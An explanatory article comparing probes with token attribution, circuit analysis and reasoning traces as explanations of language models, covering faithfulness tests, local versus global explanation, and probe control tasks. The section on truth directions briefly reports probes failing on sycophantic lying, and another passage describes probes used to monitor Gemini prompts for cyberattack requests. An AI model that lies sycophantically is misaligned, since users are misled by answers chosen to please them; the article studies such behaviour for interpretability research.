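# Probes as global explanations of language models, compared with token attribution, circuit analysis and reasoning traces

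## What the four methods examine in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Its developers choose how the network learns, but they don't write the billions of numbers that result. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One of their standard tools is the probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They use it to test whether some property of the text, such as its sentiment, can be detected in those activations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies probes as global explanations, which describe a model in general rather than a single output.

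There are at least three other ways to explain what a language model does. Token attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to an output. Circuit analysis traces the output back through the parts of the network that produced it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the reader an explanation in ordinary language.

All four concern the same computation, and they are hard to compare without a rough picture of it. Take a model that receives the review "The film was not good", then the cue "Sentiment:", and answers "negative". (This is an invented example with invented numbers, for illustration only.)

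### From the prompt to the answer

The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Most English tokens are roughly words, but a 12-word German title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. Suppose the review prompt becomes seven tokens: the review's five words, "Sentiment" and the colon.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. The resulting lists pass through a stack of layers. This design, the transformer, underlies nearly all current chat assistants. Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) chapter on transformers gives the length of each list as 512 in the original 2017 model, and the number of layers as 12 in a small version of GPT-3 and 96 in the large one. Each layer produces a new list of numbers,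 called an activation, at each token position. A model with 24 layers therefore produces 168 activations for the seven-token prompt, not counting the intermediate results inside each layer. Reading information from "the activations" first requires choosing a layer and a position.

A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so each token position has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ turns the activation $h_{\ell-1}$ into

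$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the layer's attention module, MLP is a small network called a multilayer perceptron, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention has added its output. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The last activation is the embedding plus one contribution from each component, and this split is useful for studying the model. However, what a late layer contributes depends on what earlier layers added.

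Attention is the only component that brings in information from other tokens. At its core it is a weighted sum,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the activation at token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much of it goes into the result at token $i$. The model computes the weights afresh for every text, by comparing a "query" vector made from token $i$ with a "key" vector made from each token $j$. A layer runs several of these operations side by side. Each one is an attention head, with its own way of computing the weights, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. The original transformer had eight per layer.

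The condition $j \le i$ under the sum means that the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The activation at "it" may carry information about both the chicken and the road, since the words that would show which one "it" refers to ("was too tired" or "was too wide") come later. In the review, the activations at "film" are the same whether the text continues "was not good" or "was wonderful", so no method can find the reviewer's verdict at that position. The negation can affect the activations only from "not" onwards.

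The MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information or retrieving facts. The network's individual units, or neurons, frequently respond to several concepts with no obvious connection, so a researcher often cannot find a single number that stands for one concept, such as "negative". Much research therefore looks for patterns across a whole activation instead.

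At the top of the stack the model takes the last activation at the last position, here the colon, and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose "negative" gets a logit of 3.1 and "positive" 1.1, and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "negative" is then

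$$\frac{e^{3.1}}{e^{3.1}+e^{1.1}} \approx 0.88$$

The software that runs the model can either pick the most probable token every time or sample one according to the probabilities. With sampling, this model would answer "positive" about one time in eight. A single answer is therefore a noisy record of what the model computed, so researchers often explain the difference between two logits instead, which here is 2.0 in favour of "negative".

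The model generates longer text by adding each new token to the input and repeating the procedure. In a worked example by Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and once "all" is added, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Similarly, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. The model can use those words through attention, but the architecture doesn't require it to rely on them heavily or to use them as a human reader would.

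### Gradients, ablations and held-out tests

Three general techniques turn up in nearly all work on these explanations.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a number in the computation changed very slightly. Zhao and colleagues write the sensitivity of the output $f(x)$ to the input $x_j$ as the partial derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x_j$. If the gradient of the logit difference with respect to one number in the embedding of "good" is −0.5, raising that number by 0.01 lowers the difference by about 0.005.

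An ablation takes some part out of the computation and measures what happens. The course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) give the reasoning: a component matters if the model behaves differently once someone has changed or removed it. "Removing" usually means overwriting the component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average over many texts. In symbols close to those of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components $S$ on the input $x$ is

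$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ overwritten})$$

where $M$ is whatever the researcher has chosen to measure. If $M$ is the logit difference, and it falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when a researcher overwrites one attention head, the head's effect is 1.6. One can do the same to the input and delete a word. The choice of replacement matters in both cases. Zeros may be a value that the component never produces in normal use, and a sentence with a hole in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the measured effect can come from the strangeness of the intervention.

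Gradients are popular largely because they take little compute. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input number, while ablation needs a new run for every part a researcher wants to test. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss the effect of removing a whole word. When a probability is already close to 1, its curve is nearly flat, and the gradient for a word can be close to zero even though deleting that word would flip the answer.

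A held-out test set consists of examples that a researcher sets aside before fitting anything. With 1,000 labelled reviews, one might train a classifier on 800 and score it on the other 200, since a flexible enough classifier can get the first 800 right by memorising them. This guards against memorisation only if the test examples are new. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in a language model's training text can inflate its score. A held-out set also doesn't protect against quirks that the training and test examples share. If "not" happens to occur only in the negative reviews, a classifier that merely detects that word will do very well on the 200.

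### When an explanation counts as faithful

The language model itself can have the same quirk. Two models might both label "The film was not good" as negative. The first combines "not" with "good" to get a negative meaning, while the second has learned a shortcut and treats "not" as a sign of a negative review, whatever follows it. Both give the same answer for this review, and they may well write the same reason, "'Not' reverses 'good', so the review is negative." That reason is equally believable for both models, but it is a fair description of only the first.

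Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing people find the explanation. The sentence about "not" and "good" is equally plausible for both models but faithful to only one.

The definition is simple but hard to apply. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adopts it but notes that the field has no agreed formal version. The deeper problem, as Sun points out, is that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and check an explanation against it. Researchers can inspect all the activations, but these aren't labelled with reasons. They therefore use indirect tests, which differ with the kind of explanation. For word scores, a common test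 deletes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. For circuits, Barez and colleagues report that researchers often require that the behaviour breaks down without the circuit and that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is overwritten.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that applies to written explanations of any task. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with and without the explanation, and each time tries to predict what the model will do on a closely related input. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. For example, someone who has read that "not" reverses "good" will expect the model to label "The film was not bad" as positive. The first of the two imaginary models does, but the second labels it negative, so the explanation has misled the reader.

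This test is sensible and measures something people want from an explanation. However, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* objected that earlier tests look only at outputs, and the same objection applies here. Such tests show whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, but not whether the explanation describes the computation. A third model could label both reviews correctly because it had memorised "not good" and "not bad" as fixed phrases, and the explanation would still pass the test.

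The choice of faithfulness test matters because the tests don't always agree. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of how faithful their written reasoning is, and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete without the test used to support it.

### Four results for one review

The four methods return different objects when applied to the review. A probe returns a score, say 0.93 for negative sentiment, computed from the layer 20 activation at the colon. Token attribution returns a number for every word, perhaps 2.6 for "not", −0.7 for "good", 0.1 for "film" and 0 for the others. A positive number means the word pushed the model towards "negative". Circuit analysis returns a path through the model. A head in layer 6 carries information from "not" to the position of "good", an MLP in layer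 9 combines the two, and a head in layer 17 takes the result to the colon, where it raises the logit of "negative". The reasoning trace is the sentence the model wrote, "'Not' reverses 'good', so the review is negative."

None of these methods can replace the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison is a good one because a thermometer measures temperature but doesn't show where the heat comes from or what it does. The probe's 0.93 could be the same for the model that combines "not" with "good" and for the one that reacts to "not" alone. Word scores have a similar limitation, because both models' outputs would be sensitive to "not". The circuits should differ, since only the first model needs a step that joins "not" to "good". But a circuit is by far the most laborious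 of the four to obtain, and a path found for one review may not be the path the model uses for the next.

A probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations. Token attribution shows which input words influenced the output, and circuit analysis shows which components produced it. A reasoning trace contains the model's written account of what it did.

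## Local and global explanation

All four results for the review, including the probe's score of 0.93, concern a single input. Zhao and colleagues still classify probes as global explanations and token attribution as local. This is partly because of how researchers build probes and partly because surveys use the word "global" in two different ways.

### Definitions

A local explanation is an account of one output on one input. It depends on the model $f$ and the input $x$, and it can change completely when $x$ changes. A global explanation is an account meant to hold over a whole range of inputs. It depends on $f$ and on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is a range of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. English film reviews are an example. One can write a global claim as

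$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\text{the claim holds for } f \text{ on } x\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The claim must be true for at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, up to one review in twenty may be an exception.

Published definitions differ mainly in how broad they make $\mathcal{D}$ and how many exceptions they allow. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) requires a global explanation to be valid for every valid input. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) requires it to be valid for all or most inputs. The stricter requirement cannot be tested in full for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $8 \times 10^{32}$ different prompts of seven tokens. Researchers instead test a sample and assume that similar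 inputs will give similar results.

Local explanations usually cover slightly more than one input too. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, define a local explanation as a simple function $g$ that approximates the model in a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$, meaning inputs close to $x$. The best $g$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

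The first term measures how badly $g$ matches the model in the neighbourhood, $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For "The film was not good", the neighbourhood could be the 32 texts made by deleting none, some or all of the five words, and $g$ could be a sum with one weight per word. Those weights describe the model's answers only for this review and its near variants. The definition suits word scores much better than reasoning traces, which Atakishiyev and colleagues also count as local. A trace such as "'Not' reverses 'good'" is not a function that we can run on the other 31 texts to compare its output with the model's.

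Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, calls a method global if it fits parameters to a sample of inputs, which should normally be representative, and local if it can work from a single input. (Søgaard counts methods that fit the weights of $g$ as local, because they can start from one review.) On this definition a probe is global, because it has to be trained on many labelled activations before it can score even one, and a gradient is local. This definition explains the usual classification of probes better than the others do. However, it classifies methods by how they work, while people who read an explanation usually want to know how far the finding extends.

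### Two meanings of "global"

Some authors call an explanation global because it covers many inputs, others because it concerns what the model has stored rather than what it outputs.

Saha and colleagues define global explanations as accounts of a model's overall behaviour. In their example from search engines, a ranking method tends to favour short documents if it uses one statistical adjustment and not another, which anyone can check by looking at the rankings. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, instead describe global analysis as the study of the knowledge or linguistic properties encoded in a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues use both meanings. They first describe global explanation as a broad understanding of how the model works, and a few pages later as an account of what its neurons, layers and larger modules have encoded. *Probabilistic Attribution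 For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts both behaviour and internalised knowledge at a single global level.

An explanation can be local or global, and it can describe either behaviour or encoding. All four combinations occur. In the review example, the word scores describe behaviour on one input, and the probe's output of 0.93 describes what one activation encodes. If a researcher then found that the model labels 97% of reviews containing "not" as negative, that would be a claim about behaviour over many inputs. If a probe at layer 20 classified 95% of held-out reviews correctly, that would support a claim about encoding over many inputs.

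*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probes find correlations without establishing that the model uses the information they detect. A reader who sees probes listed as global explanations may therefore confuse what the model encodes with what drives its behaviour, and expect probes to explain that behaviour in general.

### How surveys sort the methods

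The classification of probes as global comes largely from two surveys, although Søgaard had already classed them as global by his own criterion. Zhao and colleagues placed token attribution under local explanation, along with attention weights and explanations by example or in natural language. They placed probing, the analysis of single neurons and concept-based methods under global explanation. Concept-based methods measure how much a concept chosen by people, such as positive adjectives, affects a prediction. The same part of the survey discusses circuits separately, because circuit research treats parts of the network as functional components.

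Zhao and colleagues drew up these lists for models that developers fine-tune for one task, such as sentiment classification. They discuss chain-of-thought reasoning in a later chapter, on models that people use through prompts, and don't include it in either the local or the global list. The kind of model matters for the definition because "the model in general" is much vaguer for a chat assistant, which can receive almost any text, than for a sentiment classifier, which has an obvious range of inputs.

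Luo and Specia still classed probing as global analysis, and they added mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes circuit analysis, to the same category. Under local analysis they put token attribution and the study of transformer blocks, the attention and MLP modules inside each layer. The boundary between block analysis and mechanistic interpretability is not firm. They cite the same 2023 work by Dar and colleagues under both, and that work interprets a model's parameters without running the model on any input, so it is hard to see how it could be local.

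The 2025 surveys keep the terms "local" and "global" but disagree about which applies to circuits. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "global" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms, and mention probing as one way to find the parts of a mechanism. In June, *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) labelled ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, as local. In September, a related survey, also called *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), labelled it global. Both Palikhe surveys list six probing methods and label four as global, one as local and one as both.

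| Survey | Token attribution | Probing | Circuits | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Local | Global | Separate discussion within the global part | Outside the division |
| Luo and Specia, 2024 | Local | Global | Global | No category |
| Palikhe and colleagues, June 2025 | Local | Mostly global | Local (ACDC) | Local |
| Palikhe and colleagues, September 2025 | Local | Mostly global | Global (ACDC) | Local |
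| Atakishiyev and colleagues, 2025 | Local | A tool for mechanistic analysis | Global | Local |

Disagreement over which explanation methods are local and which are global is older than surveys of language models. Søgaard compared ten taxonomies of explanation methods. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of these were classified inconsistently, either on whether they were local or global or on a related distinction.

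Several papers from 2026 organise the field in other ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* distinguishes feature attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability and natural-language explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* divides methods into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic, and puts probes in the concept-based group. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) separates methods that locate the components responsible for a behaviour from methods that change them, and puts probing in the first group. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* still has local and global levels, but adds mechanistic interpretability as a third. The newer divisions are more helpful for choosing a tool because they are based on what a method examines or does, but they don't show how far a result extends beyond the inputs a researcher tried.

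### Five hard cases

The probe's score of 0.93 for one review is a result about one activation, although training the probe required many reviews. Søgaard notes that in a closely related method, which learns a direction in the activations for a chosen concept, the function is global while its output depends on the input. The same is true of the probe. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) allow for methods that explain general behaviour and single instances at once. A similar double role could be why Palikhe and colleagues label one kind of probing as both global and local.

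The global finding is the probe's accuracy on held-out reviews, and the reliability of the local score for any one review depends on that accuracy. Søgaard argues that a method fitted to a sample can at best be faithful up to some expected error, and only on inputs from the same distribution. If the probe is wrong about 5% of held-out reviews, its score for a given review may be one of those mistakes. The 5% figure doesn't apply to other kinds of text, such as legal contracts.

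Averaging token scores over a corpus produces a global summary from a local method. Suppose "not" has an average score of 2.1 over a thousand reviews that contain it. Søgaard would still call the method local, because computing each score requires only one review, but the average describes the model's behaviour across reviews that contain "not".

Attribution graphs can describe a mechanism in detail, but they are still local explanations because they describe a model's computation on chosen prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*. Their method replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute, trained to imitate them, and traces the steps of the computation. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents the graphs as a source of hypotheses about circuits that researchers can test with interventions.

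*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws graphs between small pieces of a model's weights, using gradients to measure the strength of each connection. These strengths depend on the input, partly because gradients are tiny where a softmax is nearly flat, so the paper gives a reason not to generalise from one prompt. A global measure would require a better description of how the pieces interact nonlinearly. This dependence on the input counts against equating "global" with "mechanistic", as Atakishiyev and colleagues do. It also exposes a weakness in Søgaard's criterion, which would seem to make Ameisen and colleagues' method global because they fit their substitute to data, although each graph covers one prompt.

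A circuit for a whole task can more plausibly be called global. Luo and Specia describe a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the prompt, Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody formally specifies the task. In practice, the task is a dataset of inputs and expected outputs, and researchers generally look for a circuit that, on its own, preserves at least 80% of the model's behaviour on held-out examples. The claim is therefore global over that dataset, not over every sentence that a person would recognise as the same task. The procedure also returns one circuit even if the model uses different mechanisms for different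 inputs, and *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that no single circuit covers this task.

The last case is a model's description of its own habits. When asked how it judges reviews, the model in the example might write, "I consider the whole sentence, including any negation." This is one output on one prompt, and sampling again could produce a different one. But it is a general claim about the model's behaviour, whereas a reasoning trace concerns the answer at hand. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a language model would need a built-in model of itself to convey its internal functions accurately, and that existing language models have none.

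They assert this more than they demonstrate it. Even if they are right, the description could be correct, because a model might have learned from its training text how language models usually handle negation. It is sensible to treat the description as a hypothesis and check it on a few hundred reviews with and without negation.

### What a global claim has to specify

These cases suggest that "local" and "global" are better labels for claims than for methods. A global claim about a language model has to specify the range of inputs it covers, the property it describes, and whether it is about what the model encodes or how it behaves.

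A global claim should cover only the kinds of inputs that were tested. A probe trained and tested on film reviews supports a claim about film reviews, and extending it to political speeches requires new tests. The claim should also define the property precisely, because "sentiment" could mean the reviewer's opinion of the film, the label an annotator chose, or the presence of negative words. These agree in most reviews, but "not bad" contains a negative word and expresses a favourable opinion. Decoding a property from activations is evidence about encoding, while a claim about behaviour requires looking at outputs, and usually at how they change when a researcher changes the input or the computation.

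"The model understands negation" meets none of the three requirements. A claim about encoding that meets them might be that, in English film reviews of under 100 words, a probe on the layer 20 activation at the last token can distinguish negated praise from plain praise. The matching claim about behaviour might be that, for the same reviews, deleting the negation changes the model's answer from negative to positive. Either claim could be true while the other is false. The model might encode the negation but not use it when it answers, or the negation might affect the answer through activations the probe didn't examine.

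## What a probe measures

Training a probe is ordinary machine learning. Interpreting a good score is harder, and researchers have argued about how to do it since at least 2019.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to probe for sentiment and has 1,000 film reviews that people labelled as positive or negative. The researcher runs the reviews through the language model and saves one activation for each, say from layer 20 at the colon after "Sentiment". The model's weights stay frozen, because otherwise a high score might only show that the model can learn about sentiment, not that it already had. The researcher then trains a classifier on 800 of the saved activations, scores it on the other 200, and repeats this at other layers to see where sentiment is easiest to detect.

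The most common classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$ called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, a probe might have weights (2, −1) and no bias. If the activation for "The film was not good" is (0.2, 1.9), the score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 1.9 = −1.5. The probability of "positive" is then about 0.18, so the probe classifies the review as negative. Real activations often have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

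Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i \log P(\text{correct label}_i)$, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The trained weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers usually mean something like $w$ when they speak of a "sentiment direction" or a "truth direction".

One position is not always enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to one of Google's Gemini models. The incriminating words can be anywhere in such a prompt. The simplest solution is to average the linear score over all $n$ tokens:

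$$f_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

An average dilutes evidence that sits on only a few tokens, however. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after it has passed through a small MLP, the score of an attention probe with one head is

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot y_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{q \cdot y_m}}$$

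The vector $q$ determines how much a token counts, and $v$ determines whether that token raises or lowers the score. A probe with several heads adds up their scores.

If only one token in a 70-token review carries any evidence, with a score of −3, and all the others score 0, the average is −0.04. The linear probe's probability of "positive" is then 0.49, which is close to chance. If $q \cdot y_j$ is 4 for the informative token and 0 for the rest, that token gets 44% of the weight, so the score becomes −1.3 and the probability falls to 0.21.

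Detecting the sentiment of "The film was not good" doesn't require an attention probe, because the colon comes after every word of the review and the model's own attention can move information about sentiment there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models do something similar, gathering this information at punctuation marks and names, which have no sentiment of their own.

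### Grammar, sentiment and truth

Much of the early research on probes was about grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning used a structural probe to look for a linear transformation that makes the distances between word activations match the distances between the same words in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. The same transformation has to work for every sentence, so success is a global finding about how the model encodes grammar. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites this work as an example of probes recovering syntactic structure.

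*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction captures most of the encoding of sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a shared direction, along with differences between positive and negative text that vary with usage. A single direction therefore approximates the encoding well but leaves out part of it.

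Researchers disagree more about whether models represent truth along a single direction. According to the summary in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true from false statements in several model families and across subjects, while later researchers found that truth probes transfer between similar tasks but fail between very different ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) partly reconciles these results. It tested linear probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of dishonesty. The probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, where the model tells users what they want to hear. However, a probe trained on all the domains together performed well. This suggests that a general direction does exist, but that training on a single domain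 may produce a different one that fits the examples equally well. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), it is still an open question whether correctness lies along one direction, or needs several or a nonlinear probe.

### The argument from accuracy to explanation

Suppose someone wants to use a probe to explain how a model behaves over a range of inputs. The argument needs three premises:

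1. The probe is accurate on held-out data.
2. The accuracy reflects the property, not a correlate of it or the probe's own learning.
3. The model uses the property when it produces its output.

Premises 1 and 2 together support a global claim about encoding. Extending that claim to behaviour also requires premise 3, which has to be tested with experiments that change the activations.

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of the reviews are positive, a probe can score 90% by predicting "positive" every time, without using the activations. The test set also has to be large enough. With 200 held-out reviews, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so scores of 95% at layer 20 and 96% at layer 21 are very little evidence that the layers differ.

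In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for part of speech, meaning whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on. The probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. When they trained the probe with a different random seed, the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%, so the second layer scored higher.

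These problems have simple remedies, such as more data and several seeds. Premise 2 is much harder to establish.

### Control tasks

Part-of-speech tagging shows how a probe might learn a task itself. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If an activation reveals which word the model is processing, a flexible probe can memorise each word's usual tag. It will then score well even if the model encodes only the word's identity and nothing about its grammar.

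Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this capacity. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. "Run" might always be a preposition, for instance. This control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but the tags no longer have anything to do with grammar. The probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

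$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were as follows.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large MLP can also learn nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not.

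Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to access, which helps with both tasks.

A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but as Barez and colleagues note in their survey, we can't tell whether it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier. Its method scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the activations. This doubt seems justified, because although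 Hewitt and Liang's tags are assigned at random, each word always gets the same tag, and the activations encode the word.

Sentiment has no equally obvious control task, because the label belongs to a whole review and the same review rarely occurs twice. A researcher has to find something that recurs and might predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a reasoning trace will succeed. There, the recurring feature is the activation's position in the trace. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position.

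One of the paper's controls gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at that position, so that position doesn't help tell them apart. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so position cannot account for all of their success.

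### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on choices such as the probe's size. Voita and Titov proposed a measure that accounts for how hard the probe's accuracy is to achieve.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she needs one bit for each positive-or-negative label. With a probe, she needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gives probability $p$. For the toy probe and "The film was not good", the label "negative" takes 0.29 bits, while "positive" would have taken 2.45.

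However, Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In Voita and Titov's variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights too, and a complicated probe costs more bits. Their online code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total is

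$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_i} \big(-\log_2 P_{i-1}(c_j \mid h_j)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first of the $S$ blocks. For each example $j$ in a later block $B_i$, $P_{i-1}$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the earlier blocks assigns to the correct label $c_j$, given the activation $h_j$. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, most of the blocks add little to the total, so the total is small.

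Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

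Voita and Titov's measure, description length, also helps distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, on which probes were already known to do surprisingly well. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. In this comparison, a part-of-speech probe on the first layer still scored 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained model. The description lengths were further apart, at 273 kilobits for the random network and 209 for the trained one. The measure doesn't always favour the trained network, though. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54 kilobits against 57, while the online code was shorter for the trained one, at 55 against 65.

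### The information already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should restrain their probes at all. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

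$H(T)$ is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but the probe's average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ is never lower, so each probe gives a lower bound on the information. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, so that $H(T)$ is one bit. If a linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about sentiment, and if an MLP lowers the loss to 0.2, they contain at least 0.8.

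Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the activations encode a property or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict a property from activations only if they contain information about it. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, because people learn words partly by memorising them.

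They readily accept that, by their argument, the activations can contain exactly the same information about grammar or sentiment as the text. The activations can't contain more, because they are computed from the text, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality states that computation cannot add information. If no two texts produce the same activations, the activations can't contain less either, because one could in principle recover the text from them.

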